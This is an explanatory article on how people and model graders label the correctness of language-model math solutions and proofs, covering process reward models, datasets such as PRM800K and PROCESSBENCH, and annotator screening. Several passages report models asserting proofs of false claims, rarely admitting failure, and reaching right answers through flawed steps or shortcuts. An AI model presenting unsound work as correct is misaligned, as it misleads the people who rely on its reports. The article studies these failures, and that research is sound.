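# Labeling the correctness of mathematical reasoning and proofs written by language models

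## Why mathematical reasoning is checked step by step, and by whom

A large language model is a program that writes text one short piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. On a mathematics problem, current models write out their working before they state a result, because they get more problems right that way. A judge then has to decide whether the working is correct. The recorded verdict is called a label, and it can cover a whole solution or a single step. A step is a part of the solution, usually a line or a short paragraph, that the judge assesses separately.

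*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 model-written solutions with expert labels, gives the example of a problem that asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The model's first two steps correctly use the fact that cosine repeats every 360° to get cos 208°. The third step uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). The fourth step uses the fact that cosine is an even function to rewrite this as cos 28°, which gives n = 28 instead of the correct 152. This step relies on a true statement about cosine but builds on the earlier error, so judges could reasonably disagree about whether to mark it correct. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues asked their experts to identify only the earliest error.

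Solutions aren't always divided into clear steps. Some models start a new paragraph after every equation and others hardly ever do, so Zheng and colleagues had another model divide the text again before the experts read it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) instead trained their model to write each step on its own line.

### Final answers and proofs

For the cosine problem, a program can do part of the judging by comparing 28 with 152 and rejecting the solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) could rely on exact character matching because every answer in GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems it used, is a whole number. Formulas need a looser test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) accepted any number within 5% of the reference and any formula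 algebraically equivalent to it.

Checks like these scale to millions of solutions, but they depend on an answer key that is sometimes flawed. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and judged the reference answer incorrect or unphysical in 16 of them.

A proof can't be graded by comparing its final answer with a known one, because the problem already states the conclusion. An attempt to prove that √2 is irrational ends with "√2 is irrational" whether or not the argument is sound. Readers also can't rely on the model to admit that it failed. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions examined, the model admitted failure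 in only 114, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3.

A newer test supports the same point using false statements, which have no proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT run to evaluate models on mathematics. The MathArena team took claims from the abstracts of recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 72% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 38% and Claude Opus 4.6 in under 5%. For most models, a confident conclusion is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct, and someone has to read the steps leading to it.

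### Feedback on outcomes, feedback on steps

Developers use many of these labels for training. Outcome supervision gives feedback based only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution. If a ten-step solution goes wrong in the sixth step, outcome supervision shows only that the solution is wrong, and process supervision also shows where the error is. Lightman and colleagues point out that the two carry the same information for a correct solution, since every step in it is correct.

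Human step labels are expensive, so researchers collect a limited number and use them to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step of a new solution is correct. An outcome reward model makes the same prediction, but its only training signal is the final answer.

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first comprehensive comparison, on GSM8K. Final-answer errors came out nearly the same: 16.6% for models that learned from final-answer correctness and 14.8% for models that learned to imitate human-written solutions, with reward models helping in both cases. The quality of the reasoning was another matter. The team also measured trace error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step. Reinforcement learning directly on final answers never got this below 12.4%, and the best process-based method reached 3.8%. (The best earlier result, from another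 group, was 14.0%.)

An outcome reward model unexpectedly reduced trace error to 3.4%. Its predictions agreed more with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be a quirk of the dataset, and on grade-school problems, wrong steps and wrong answers plausibly occur together most of the time. The trace error figures are also noisy. The 3.4% would be 0% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 6.8% if one rater were enough.

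Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder competition problems from the MATH dataset, using far more labels, 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For each of 500 test problems, they generated 1,860 solutions, used each reward model to select the best one, and checked its final answer by machine. The process reward model selected a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, and the outcome reward model did so 72.4% of the time. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%.

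To rank whole solutions, the process reward model needs one number for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that step i is correct. Ten steps at 0.99 give about 0.90. A single step at 0.3 pulls the whole solution below 0.3, however good the rest is, which is roughly how one wants a chain of deductions to behave.

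The 78 versus 72 result was not a controlled comparison, because the two reward models were trained on different data and the outcome model had about ten times as much. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment on identical data, with labels from the large process reward model instead of humans. Process supervision again did better at every data size, but because the labels came from a model, this result is weaker evidence about human labels.

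Choosing among attempts at a proof depends even more on a judge, because there are no final answers to put to a vote. Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard competition problems. Of these proofs, 26% were correct. When o4-mini ranked the proofs for each problem by comparing them in pairs, the top-ranked proof was correct 47% of the time.

Training has moved the same way. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a model, SU-01, whose last training stage rewarded whole proofs. During that stage, its score on a final-answer test was already near the ceiling and stayed at about 77, while its score on a set of advanced proofs rose from 25.2 to 38.1.

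Labels also serve as an answer key for testing judges. Hard2Verify, for instance, contains 200 model-written proofs for 80 olympiad and Putnam problems (the Putnam is a North American undergraduate competition), with a correctness label on every step. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses it to measure how many of the wrong steps an automatic verifier finds and how many of the steps it flags are actually wrong.

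### Right answers from wrong steps

All this labor would be hard to justify if a right answer reliably meant right reasoning. In late 2024 it clearly did not. Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions that had reached the correct final answer, and counted those with a flawed step:

| Problem set | Level | Right-answer solutions | With a flawed step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
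| MATH | competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The solutions came from twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families, which are far behind current systems. The experts counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity, so some of these flaws are omissions rather than false statements. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions because the experts could not agree on them, which could have pushed the rates up or down. These limitations are less likely to explain the steep rise with difficulty, which appears in all twelve models.

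Models did worse when their solutions were graded as proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) summarizes a 2025 analysis in which Mahdavi and colleagues read model solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Of the solutions that reached the right final answer, 12.5% were correct throughout for o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and 0% for DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0.

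By later in 2025, some models backed their correct answers with valid proofs much more often than others. Dekoninck and colleagues gave judges solutions to recent competition problems, all with correct final answers. Of o3's solutions, 59.5% contained a correct proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as good as o3 at finding answers, so a test that checked only answers would have rated them about equal, but its accuracy fell by only about 8% when the judges also required a valid proof.

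Contest proofs have since become much easier for language models. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. The best model available before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on it. For current models, results on harder questions are more interesting.

Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions to 79 physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. Most of the errors were harmless. Eight were in an abandoned approach or were corrected within the solution, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to change the conclusion. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. In one of these, the task was to count the values in a certain spectrum that lie below 14. The model argued that two of the values are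 equal. They are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct. Such errors are hard to locate, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 labels himself.

Ren and colleagues instead counted right answers that came from a shortcut, such as a guess or a numerical search, rather than from the derivation the question is meant to test. On hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, shortcuts produced 21.0% of GPT-5.5's correct answers, 21.2% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A shortcut may contain no false steps, so step labels may not reveal it.

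These figures should be read with some caution because a panel of models did the counting, and it agreed with PhD-level experts on about 75% of a test sample. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions without shortcuts. Ren and colleagues infer that the true rates are higher than the reported ones. That follows for their sample, in which over a third of the solutions used shortcuts. If the same error rates held for a model that used shortcuts in less than about 30% of its solutions, false alarms would outnumber misses. The false-alarm rate does seem to vary, though, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems.

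The definition of a shortcut is also open to argument. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, searched nearby, and found six that multiply to the right number. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the multiplication proves the answer, and many mathematicians would accept it.

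Both studies find that a right answer from a 2026 model still doesn't guarantee a sound argument. One covers physics and the other covers shortcuts, so neither repeats the *PROCESSBENCH* count on today's models.

### The judges

For school and competition problems with short solutions, developers mostly hire contractors to do the labeling. Lightman and colleagues collected their 800,000 step labels this way.

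Graduate students and people with doctorates check the mathematics that is too advanced for contractors. Zheng and colleagues hired experts with doctoral-level training, who still hesitated over olympiad problems until the team gave them reference solutions. *QEDBENCH* (2026) relied on human experts to judge university-level proofs, and at least one model grader was far more lenient than they were.

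Former olympiad contestants usually grade contest proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 people who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. Sometimes a competition's own jury grades the proofs. The organizers of the Miklós Schweitzer undergraduate contest let MathArena submit a model's solutions in 2025, and the jury did not know that a machine had written them.

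Research mathematicians judge claims of new results, which usually have no reference solution to compare against. Sometimes only a few specialists can follow the argument.

A model grader is a language model that judges a solution or proof. Developers use model graders at every level because they are fast, and increasingly reserve human experts for auditing them. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the proofs, and a panel of IMO medalists checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 48. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the six problems of IMO 2026. A model other than the one that wrote the proof audited each attempt, and three past medalists reviewed the audits.

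A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every inference of a proof written in a formal language. It works for any mathematics that someone can translate into that language, but translating research-level mathematics is still very hard. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was the best model on MathArena's set of 41 recent research statements, and it produced a Lean proof for 17% of them. A formal proof can also leave out part of the argument it came from, so the system in *Magenta* (2026) has a model compare the proof with the original argument after Lean accepts it. For IMO 2026, a former medalist also marked the solutions.

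## What counts as a correct step

Each of these judges needs a rule for what counts as an error. When written down, this rule is called a labeling convention. Conventions differ enough that careful annotators can label the same step correct in one dataset and wrong in another. A label error is a label that is wrong under the dataset's own convention.

### Four definitions

Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a grade-school problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a "major mistake". A step has a major mistake if it contains incorrect information, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The second condition covers steps that state nothing false but commit the solver to a plan that can't work. The team labeled every step before the first major mistake as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect.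 This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

PRM800K, the set of step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, has a more detailed convention. OpenAI's manual for its labelers has four ratings: Great, Okay, Bad and Unsure. A Great step is correct, fits the steps before it, and is something a smart person might try on this problem. It must also be easy to verify, usually within about 30 seconds. Labelers could use a calculator or look up a theorem with a quick web search. If they needed pen and paper, they had to mark the step Bad even if it was true, because the model had not explained it well enough.

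The Okay label is for steps that are true and reasonable but add nothing, such as a restatement of the problem. The manual's example is finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Calculating 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on is Great at first, because the last digits might reveal a pattern. Somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ this becomes stalling, and labelers should switch to Okay. Unsure is for cases the manual doesn't cover, and OpenAI wanted labelers to use it sparingly. Bad is for gibberish, false statements, steps that go in circles and steps into an obvious dead end. Labelers shouldn't penalize a step for leading to a dead end that isn't obvious, because OpenAI wanted its model to learn to recover from failed attempts.

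In the released data, OpenAI stores the ratings as +1, 0 (neutral) and −1. Lightman and colleagues decided how to treat neutral steps only after they had trained the reward model. The model scored 78.2% when they counted neutral steps as correct and 77.4% when they counted them as incorrect. So the distinction between Great and Okay, which labelers had to make on every sound step, hardly affected the result.

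For PROCESSBENCH, Zheng and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the position of the earliest error, or to note that there was none. They described four typical kinds of error. Mathematical errors include wrong calculations, logical errors include invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions, and conceptual errors come from misunderstanding a concept or the problem. A completeness error is a missing condition, constraint or justification, and counts only if it affects the solution's validity. Annotators could also use their own expertise to identify other kinds of error. Two experts can therefore follow these instructions and still disagree about whether a missing justification matters.

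To make a continuation-based label, a program takes the solution up to and including the step, has a model finish it several times, and checks the final answers, without anyone reading the step. Math-Shepherd, a 2023 dataset, gets its labels this way. If k of N continuations reach the right answer, the label can be the fraction k/N, or "good" whenever k is at least 1. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) used eight continuations per step when they reproduced the method in *Beyond the First Error*.

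The "at least 1" version tends to pass too many bad steps, and too few good steps in hard problems. If a model reaches the right answer from a step one time in ten, the step has a 57% chance of a good label after eight tries (1 − 0.9⁸). The chance is the same whether the step is a blunder that the model sometimes repairs or a correct step that the model usually can't follow up.

### Truth, justification, usefulness and recoverability

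The four definitions mix four properties of a step. A step is true if its claim holds. It is justified if a reader can see why it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and useful if it brings the solution closer to completion. It is recoverable if a solver can keep the step and still reach the right answer. These properties usually occur together, but each can occur alone. The manual's problem about the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 6, shows this.

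- Truth alone: "Answer: the first digit is 1." The number does begin with a 1. But the step gives no reason, has no bearing on the last digit, and ends the solution, so the solver never gets to 6.
- Usefulness alone: "The last digits repeat every three powers, so only the remainder of 10,000 divided by 3 matters." Looking for a cycle is the right idea. The cycle actually has length four (2, 4, 8, 6), the step offers no evidence for three, and a solver who sticks to it will get the wrong answer.
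- Justification alone: "The remainder is 1, so the last digit is the same as for 2¹. Answer: 2." This follows from the false claim about cycles of three. It is also false, and brings the solver no closer to 6.
- Recoverability alone: "2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has exactly 4,000 digits." It has 3,011, and the claim is unsupported and irrelevant. Since nothing later depends on it, the solver can still find the right answer.

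The step about 4,000 digits could easily get a good continuation-based label, but Uesato and colleagues' annotators and OpenAI's would have to mark it wrong because it states something false.

| Definition | Truth | Justification | Usefulness | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | required | not required | not required | required |
| PRM800K manual | required | required, and quick to check | separates Great from Okay | only obvious dead ends are Bad |
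| Zheng and colleagues | required | required if validity depends on it | not required | not required |
| Continuation-based label | not required | not required | not required | required, but the model may take the step back |

People differ most in how they understand recoverability. Suppose a solver tries a promising substitution that leads nowhere. Under the PRM800K manual, this step can be labeled Great. Under a strict reading of Uesato and colleagues' second condition, it is a major mistake because the solver has to go back. The continuation-based label depends on whether the model that writes the continuations recovers from the dead end.

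That label can also be good when the reasoning is nonsense. In one of Uesato and colleagues' examples, a man changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculated 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2, and got the correct answer, 12.

Whether a step is useful also depends on the solution path, so Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers the final answer but no reference solution, because a reference solution might have biased them toward one path. Uesato and colleagues did provide reference solutions, but their annotators didn't have to judge progress.

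### Solving x² + x = 0

The PRM800K manual contains a worked example short enough to label under all four definitions. The equation x² + x = 0 has the solutions 0 and −1, but the model misses 0. The PRM800K ratings in the table are OpenAI's, and the other labels come from applying each definition to the same steps.

| Step | Uesato and colleagues | PRM800K manual | Zheng and colleagues | Continuation-based label |
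|---|---|---|---|---|
| The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0. | correct | Great | no error | good |
| If x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0. | correct | Great, or perhaps Okay | no error | good if a continuation adds x = 0 |
| Answer: x = −1 | incorrect | Bad | earliest error (missing case) | bad |

The second step is true because it includes the condition "if x is not 0". OpenAI also accepts the label "Okay" for this step, since the step leaves some confusion about what happens when x is 0.

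If the solver had divided by x without that condition, the step would be an invalid deduction. Annotators using any of the three human conventions should then mark the second step, instead of the third, as the first error. The continuation-based label could still be good, because a model may well add the other solution before answering.

The manual also has a version in which the solver must prove that the solutions are integers. The solver notes that −1 is an integer and writes "QED". The conclusion is true, since 0 is an integer too, but OpenAI rates the last step Bad because the solver never dealt with x = 0. If the solver adds a sentence about that case, every step is rated Great. This version can't have continuation-based labels because there is no final answer to check.

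### Stopping at the first error

All three human conventions use first-error labeling, in which annotators look for the earliest error and usually don't judge anything after it. Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* documents an annotation tool that uses this mode by default. The annotator clicks on the first incorrect step, and the program marks every earlier step correct.

The main argument for this is that correctness becomes hard to define after a mistake, as in the cosine problem. Zheng and colleagues also give a simpler case, in which a solver calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, then applies the rules of algebra correctly to the wrong number.

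Lightman and colleagues also stopped labeling at the first mistake to keep their comparison with outcome supervision simple, since step labels then added only the location of that mistake. This kept the labeling effort similar too, because without an answer key, checking whether a solution is correct already requires looking for its first mistake.

In the first phase of collecting PRM800K, labelers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from a step with a good rating. Labelers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions, some of which got stuck in endless sequences of neutral steps. Only about 5% of PRM800K came from this phase. In the second phase, labelers worked on complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

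Stopping early can leave much of a solution unlabeled, though. One example solution that OpenAI published with the data has 16 steps for finding the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The first two steps state a plan, and the labeler rated them 0 because they are not wrong but make no progress. The third step gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. The labeler rated it −1, rated some alternatives to that step, and stopped, leaving the last 13 steps unrated.

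The remaining 13 steps of the original solution have no labels. Eleven of them are true and don't depend on the mistake. They work out the prime factorization of 20! and explain how to find a greatest common factor. The last two use the wrong factorization and give 320,000 instead of 40,000. Under Uesato and colleagues' convention, all 13 would be labeled incorrect.

Whether "incorrect" is a bad label for those eleven steps depends on what the label means. Let cᵢ be 1 if step i is correct on its own and 0 if it isn't. Uesato and colleagues' label for step i is about all the steps so far:

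yᵢ = c₁ × c₂ × … × cᵢ

Under Uesato and colleagues' convention, a step is labeled 1 only if it and all earlier steps are correct, so a true step that follows an error gets a 0. In PRM800K, a label applies to the step itself, but labelers give one only if they have found no mistake in the earlier steps. A reward model trained on PRM800K labels therefore estimates the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying these estimates gives an estimate of the probability that the whole solution is correct, which is the score Lightman and colleagues wanted. With labels like Uesato and colleagues', the prediction for the last step already estimates that probability, and multiplying the predictions for all steps would count the same error several times.

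### Solutions that repair their own mistakes

First-error labeling suits solutions that never revisit earlier steps. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning in which they make a mistake, notice it and fix it. Eight of the flawed solutions that Yeadon and colleagues found had an error that the model later corrected or abandoned. Under first-error labeling, a correction is either labeled incorrect or left unlabeled. The PRM800K manual lets a labeler rate a step Great for pointing out an earlier mistake, but labeling ends at the first Bad step, so this can only happen if the labeler missed the mistake when rating the earlier step.

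Yang and colleagues checked whether existing process reward models cope with repaired solutions. They built two test sets in which every solution reached the right final answer. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model made a mistake along the way and corrected it. They then measured how often three reward models accepted the solutions:

| Reward model | No errors | Error, then repair |
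|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to labeling every step after the first error as wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the drop is largest for the Math-Shepherd model, whose training labels come from continuations. Length is another likely cause. The long, reflective solutions they study have many more steps than those in the public training sets, and they think this mismatch is one of the main reasons older reward models do worse.

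Their alternative is to label every step, with two rules for the steps after a mistake. Under the error propagation rule, a step is incorrect if it builds on earlier incorrect steps and neither corrects them nor starts a new approach. Under the error cessation rule, a step after a mistake is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

The propagation rule settles the cosine problem and Zheng and colleagues' example, where algebra with x = 2 is incorrect until the value is corrected. But the rules don't quite cover the eleven true steps about 20!. Those steps don't build on the false factorization of 200,000, correct it, or take a new approach, so an annotator would have to use their own judgment.

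Yang and colleagues included the two rules in their instructions to OpenAI's o1, which labeled about 1.7 million samples. People with bachelor's or graduate degrees then reviewed model labels on a test set and accepted 96.3% of o1's, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The reviewers saw the model's explanation next to each label, which may have made them more likely to agree.

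It is less clear that the rules lead to better reward models. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained one model on every step of a set of solutions and another on the same solutions up to the first error. A third also stopped at the first error but got extra solutions, so that it had as many labels as the model with full labeling. Each model then chose the best of 64 solutions per problem:

| Training labels | MATH, 500 problems | AIME 2024, 30 problems |
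|---|---|---|
| All steps, with the two rules | 79.2% | 23.3% |
| Up to the first error, same solutions | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, same number of labels | 79.2% | 16.7% |

The three percentages on AIME, an American high-school competition, stand for seven, six and five solved problems, which is too few to separate the methods. On MATH, the models with the same number of labels tied when choosing among 64 solutions, and the one whose labels stopped at the first error was slightly ahead when choosing among 16 or 32. Labeling every step seems to help mostly because each solution yields more labels, which is useful when solutions are scarce.

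Yang and colleagues also compared how well reward models judged individual steps. Their own model had an F1 score of 0.828, while a model trained on PRM800K had 0.758. F1 combines the share of correct steps that a model accepts with the share of accepted steps that are correct. But the test's answer key follows the two new rules, so a reward model that has learned another convention loses points on every step where the conventions differ, even if it applies its own perfectly.

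### True steps without a justification

In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a model writes every step of a proof both in English and in the language of the proof assistant Lean, and the English step is labeled according to whether Lean accepts the formal one. Lean requires a justification for every claim, even a true one. The first error in a proof is therefore the first step without sufficient justification, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. The most common error in the original pool is the "unjustified assumption", a claim not supported by the preceding steps.

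In the earlier problem of finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, suppose a solver lists the last digits of the first five powers, 2, 4, 8, 6 and 2, and writes, "So the last digits repeat every four powers." This is true, but five examples don't prove it without one more line, which is that the last digit of each power determines the last digit of the next. A verifier that has learned the strict convention should flag this step. An annotator for PROCESSBENCH could let it pass, because the missing line doesn't affect the validity of the solution. If the solver then makes an arithmetic mistake in the next step, the first error is at a different step under each convention. The verifier's early flag then counts as a miss on PROCESSBENCH, where a verifier gets credit on a flawed solution only if it finds the exact step labeled as the first error.

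Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen model in the same way, one on LeanPRM labels and one on human labels from PRM800K. The LeanPRM copy did better on four of five test sets, but on PROCESSBENCH it scored 74.9 and the PRM800K copy scored 83.0. The same model without any of this training scored 74.3, so learning from Lean's labels made almost no difference there. The team thinks the labeling convention explains most of the 8.1-point gap but writes that it has not tested this directly.

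Its evidence comes from a separate, longer training run. The team counted how often the verifier flagged a step before the one that the PROCESSBENCH experts had marked. The count rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three checkpoints, and the last figure is about one in six of the 2,221 PROCESSBENCH solutions that contain an error. This rise would be expected if the verifier were learning a stricter convention, but also if it were becoming too quick to flag errors. The training data also changed during the run, so the trend can't separate the two explanations.

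At least two other causes are possible. One is that PROCESSBENCH consists of short solutions much like those in PRM800K, which gives the PRM800K copy an advantage under any convention, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge. The other is label error in LeanPRM. The team had Claude Opus 5 reread 30 steps that had failed as unjustified assumptions, without showing it the labels, and it judged 13 of them both correct and justified. According to the team, the mathematics in most of these steps was fine and only the formal version had failed. A verifier that learns from such labels will flag sound steps, which is a mistake under any convention.

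A LeanPRM test proof shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. It concerns 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. There are nine such primes, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of which primes occur an odd number of times in a number's factorization. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. The fifth step claims that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate matching pairs. The argument is that if n is above 512, two numbers must match, so we can set them aside and repeat with the remaining n − 2.

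Lean rejected the formal version of this step, and the step is labeled "unjustified assumption", but the count in the English version is correct. The remaining numbers give at least (n − 514)/2 pairs, and the pair set aside brings this to (n − 512)/2. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected to the sixth step, which does contain an error. It counts the square roots of the products as if each pair had a different one, but different pairs can share one (2 × 18 and 4 × 9 are both 36). A careful reader of the English text could reasonably place the first error one step later than Lean did.

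Another test proof ends before showing that the two required numbers exist. Its nineteenth and last step introduces the letter S for a sum. The LeanPRM convention labels the last step of an unfinished argument incorrect, even when, as here, the step contains nothing false. All four commercial models accepted all nineteen steps. OpenAI's manual similarly required labelers to mark a final answer Bad if the solution was incomplete, but that rule covered a step presented as the end of the solution.

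Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that an audit of the early flags on PROCESSBENCH would settle the question. Experts would sort the flagged steps into those that are sound, those that are true but lack a justification, and those with an error that the original annotators missed. Only the true steps that lack a justification would support the explanation based on conventions.

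## How step annotators are screened and checked

Researchers test whether annotators can do the mathematics and follow the labeling convention with gold labels, which trusted experts fix in advance. Each annotator labels some solutions that already have gold labels, often without knowing which ones, and the researchers count how often the labels match. They can also give the same solution to two annotators and compare their labels. This doesn't require an expert, but it can't reveal a mistake that both annotators make.

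### Two raters on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues screened candidate annotators with gold labels. They picked model solutions for which three members of the team had chosen the same first major mistake, and candidates had to label at least three out of four such solutions correctly. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed, even though the problems were grade-school word problems.

For the training data, the team chose problems that its model usually got wrong, and annotators labeled three solutions to each. For 20% of the problems, a second annotator labeled the same solutions. The team then dropped every annotator who agreed with the other annotator less than 75% of the time. This removed four of the 21 annotators and 21% of the data, leaving the 9,856 step labels. The team read the disputed cases and found that these four had usually been wrong.

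The remaining annotators chose the same first error 92% of the time. Some of this raw agreement could be luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.915, close to the raw figure, because two people guessing at random would rarely choose the same step.

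If annotators err independently and rarely in the same way, 92% agreement means that each is wrong on about 4% of solutions (0.96² ≈ 0.92). Any mistakes they share would add to that rate. Uesato and colleagues say the 92% figure is too high because they measured it on the same solutions they had used to decide which annotators to drop. They expect this effect to be small, since most annotators were either clearly reliable or clearly unreliable.

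Agreement was much weaker on the solutions that the team used to measure trace error, all of which had the right final answer. Two raters judged 200 solutions from each of ten models and agreed on whether a solution contained an error 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Most of these solutions are sound, so raters who gave random verdicts at their usual rates would agree about 80% of the time. Uesato and colleagues think agreement was weaker because flaws in solutions with the right answer tend to be subtler than the obvious mistakes that often lead to a wrong one.

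This is why the trace error rates have such wide ranges. For the model with the most errors, the range is 7.9% to 31.7%. Averaged over the ten models, the rate is 2.4% if both raters must mark an error and 13.6% if one is enough. So when one rater marked a solution as flawed, the other usually did not.

Some of these marks were mistakes. The team published five randomly chosen solutions that had the right answer but in which a rater had marked an error. It disagrees with the rater about one of them, where the rater had objected to a blank line before the final answer.

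### Solutions that fool the reward model

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose solutions that were hard to judge. The small first phase, in which labelers rated alternatives for each step, mainly got the collection started. The second phase had ten rounds, called generations. In each one, a model wrote many solutions to every problem, the current reward model scored them, and a program checked the final answers. Labelers received the wrong-answer solutions that scored highest, which the team calls "convincing".

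When the reward model rates a solution highly but the final answer is wrong, the model must be mistaken about at least one step, so labeling such solutions should teach it more than labeling obvious blunders. The team retrained the model between generations. In a test that again used labels from the large reward model instead of humans, selecting mostly such solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

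The strategy probably makes human labels less accurate, because a mistake that a reward model fails to detect may also be hard for a person to spot. The program that checked answers also made occasional errors, so labelers sometimes received a correct solution that it had marked wrong.

Labelers had no reference solution, but they saw the correct final answer because it could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. In the second phase, almost every solution had a wrong final answer, so labelers could tell there was an error somewhere. This makes the error harder to miss, but may also tempt a labeler to reject a sound step.

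Before the second phase, every labeler labeled 30 solutions in which researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect. OpenAI admitted only labelers who agreed with these gold labels at least 75% of the time. It then hid 10 to 20 more gold questions in each of the ten generations, and used the results to remove labelers whose quality had dropped too far and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

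OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions but used only about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training. Lightman and colleagues say they left out labels that came from quality control questions or from tasks the labeler couldn't complete. They don't mention discarding the earlier work of labelers they removed, so some of those labelers' mistakes may still be in the training data.

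### What a 75% pass mark rules out

A test with 30 questions is good at excluding people who guess or don't pay attention. Suppose that a labeler has a fixed chance of matching the gold label on each question. The pass mark then requires 23 matches out of 30. The table shows how likely the labeler is to pass, and compares this with the test that Uesato and colleagues used:

| Chance of matching the gold label | Passes with 3 of 4 | Passes with 23 of 30 |
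|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 48% | 4% |
| 70% | 65% | 28% |
| 80% | 82% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

A labeler who is right half the time almost never passes OpenAI's test, but one who is wrong on 30% of the questions has a 28% chance of passing. Uesato and colleagues used a four-question test, which nearly a third of labelers who are right half the time would pass. They therefore depended more on their later check, in which two people labeled the same solution.

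The share of wrong labels in PRM800K could be far below the quarter that the pass mark allows on gold questions. The pass mark is a minimum, and most labelers may have done much better. Each gold question also covers a whole solution, and PRM800K has about eleven labels per solution. A labeler who got a quarter of the solutions wrong, with one bad label in each, would have mislabeled only about 2% of the steps. These bad labels would matter disproportionately, because they would tend to be at or near the first error in a solution, which is what the reward model most needs to learn.

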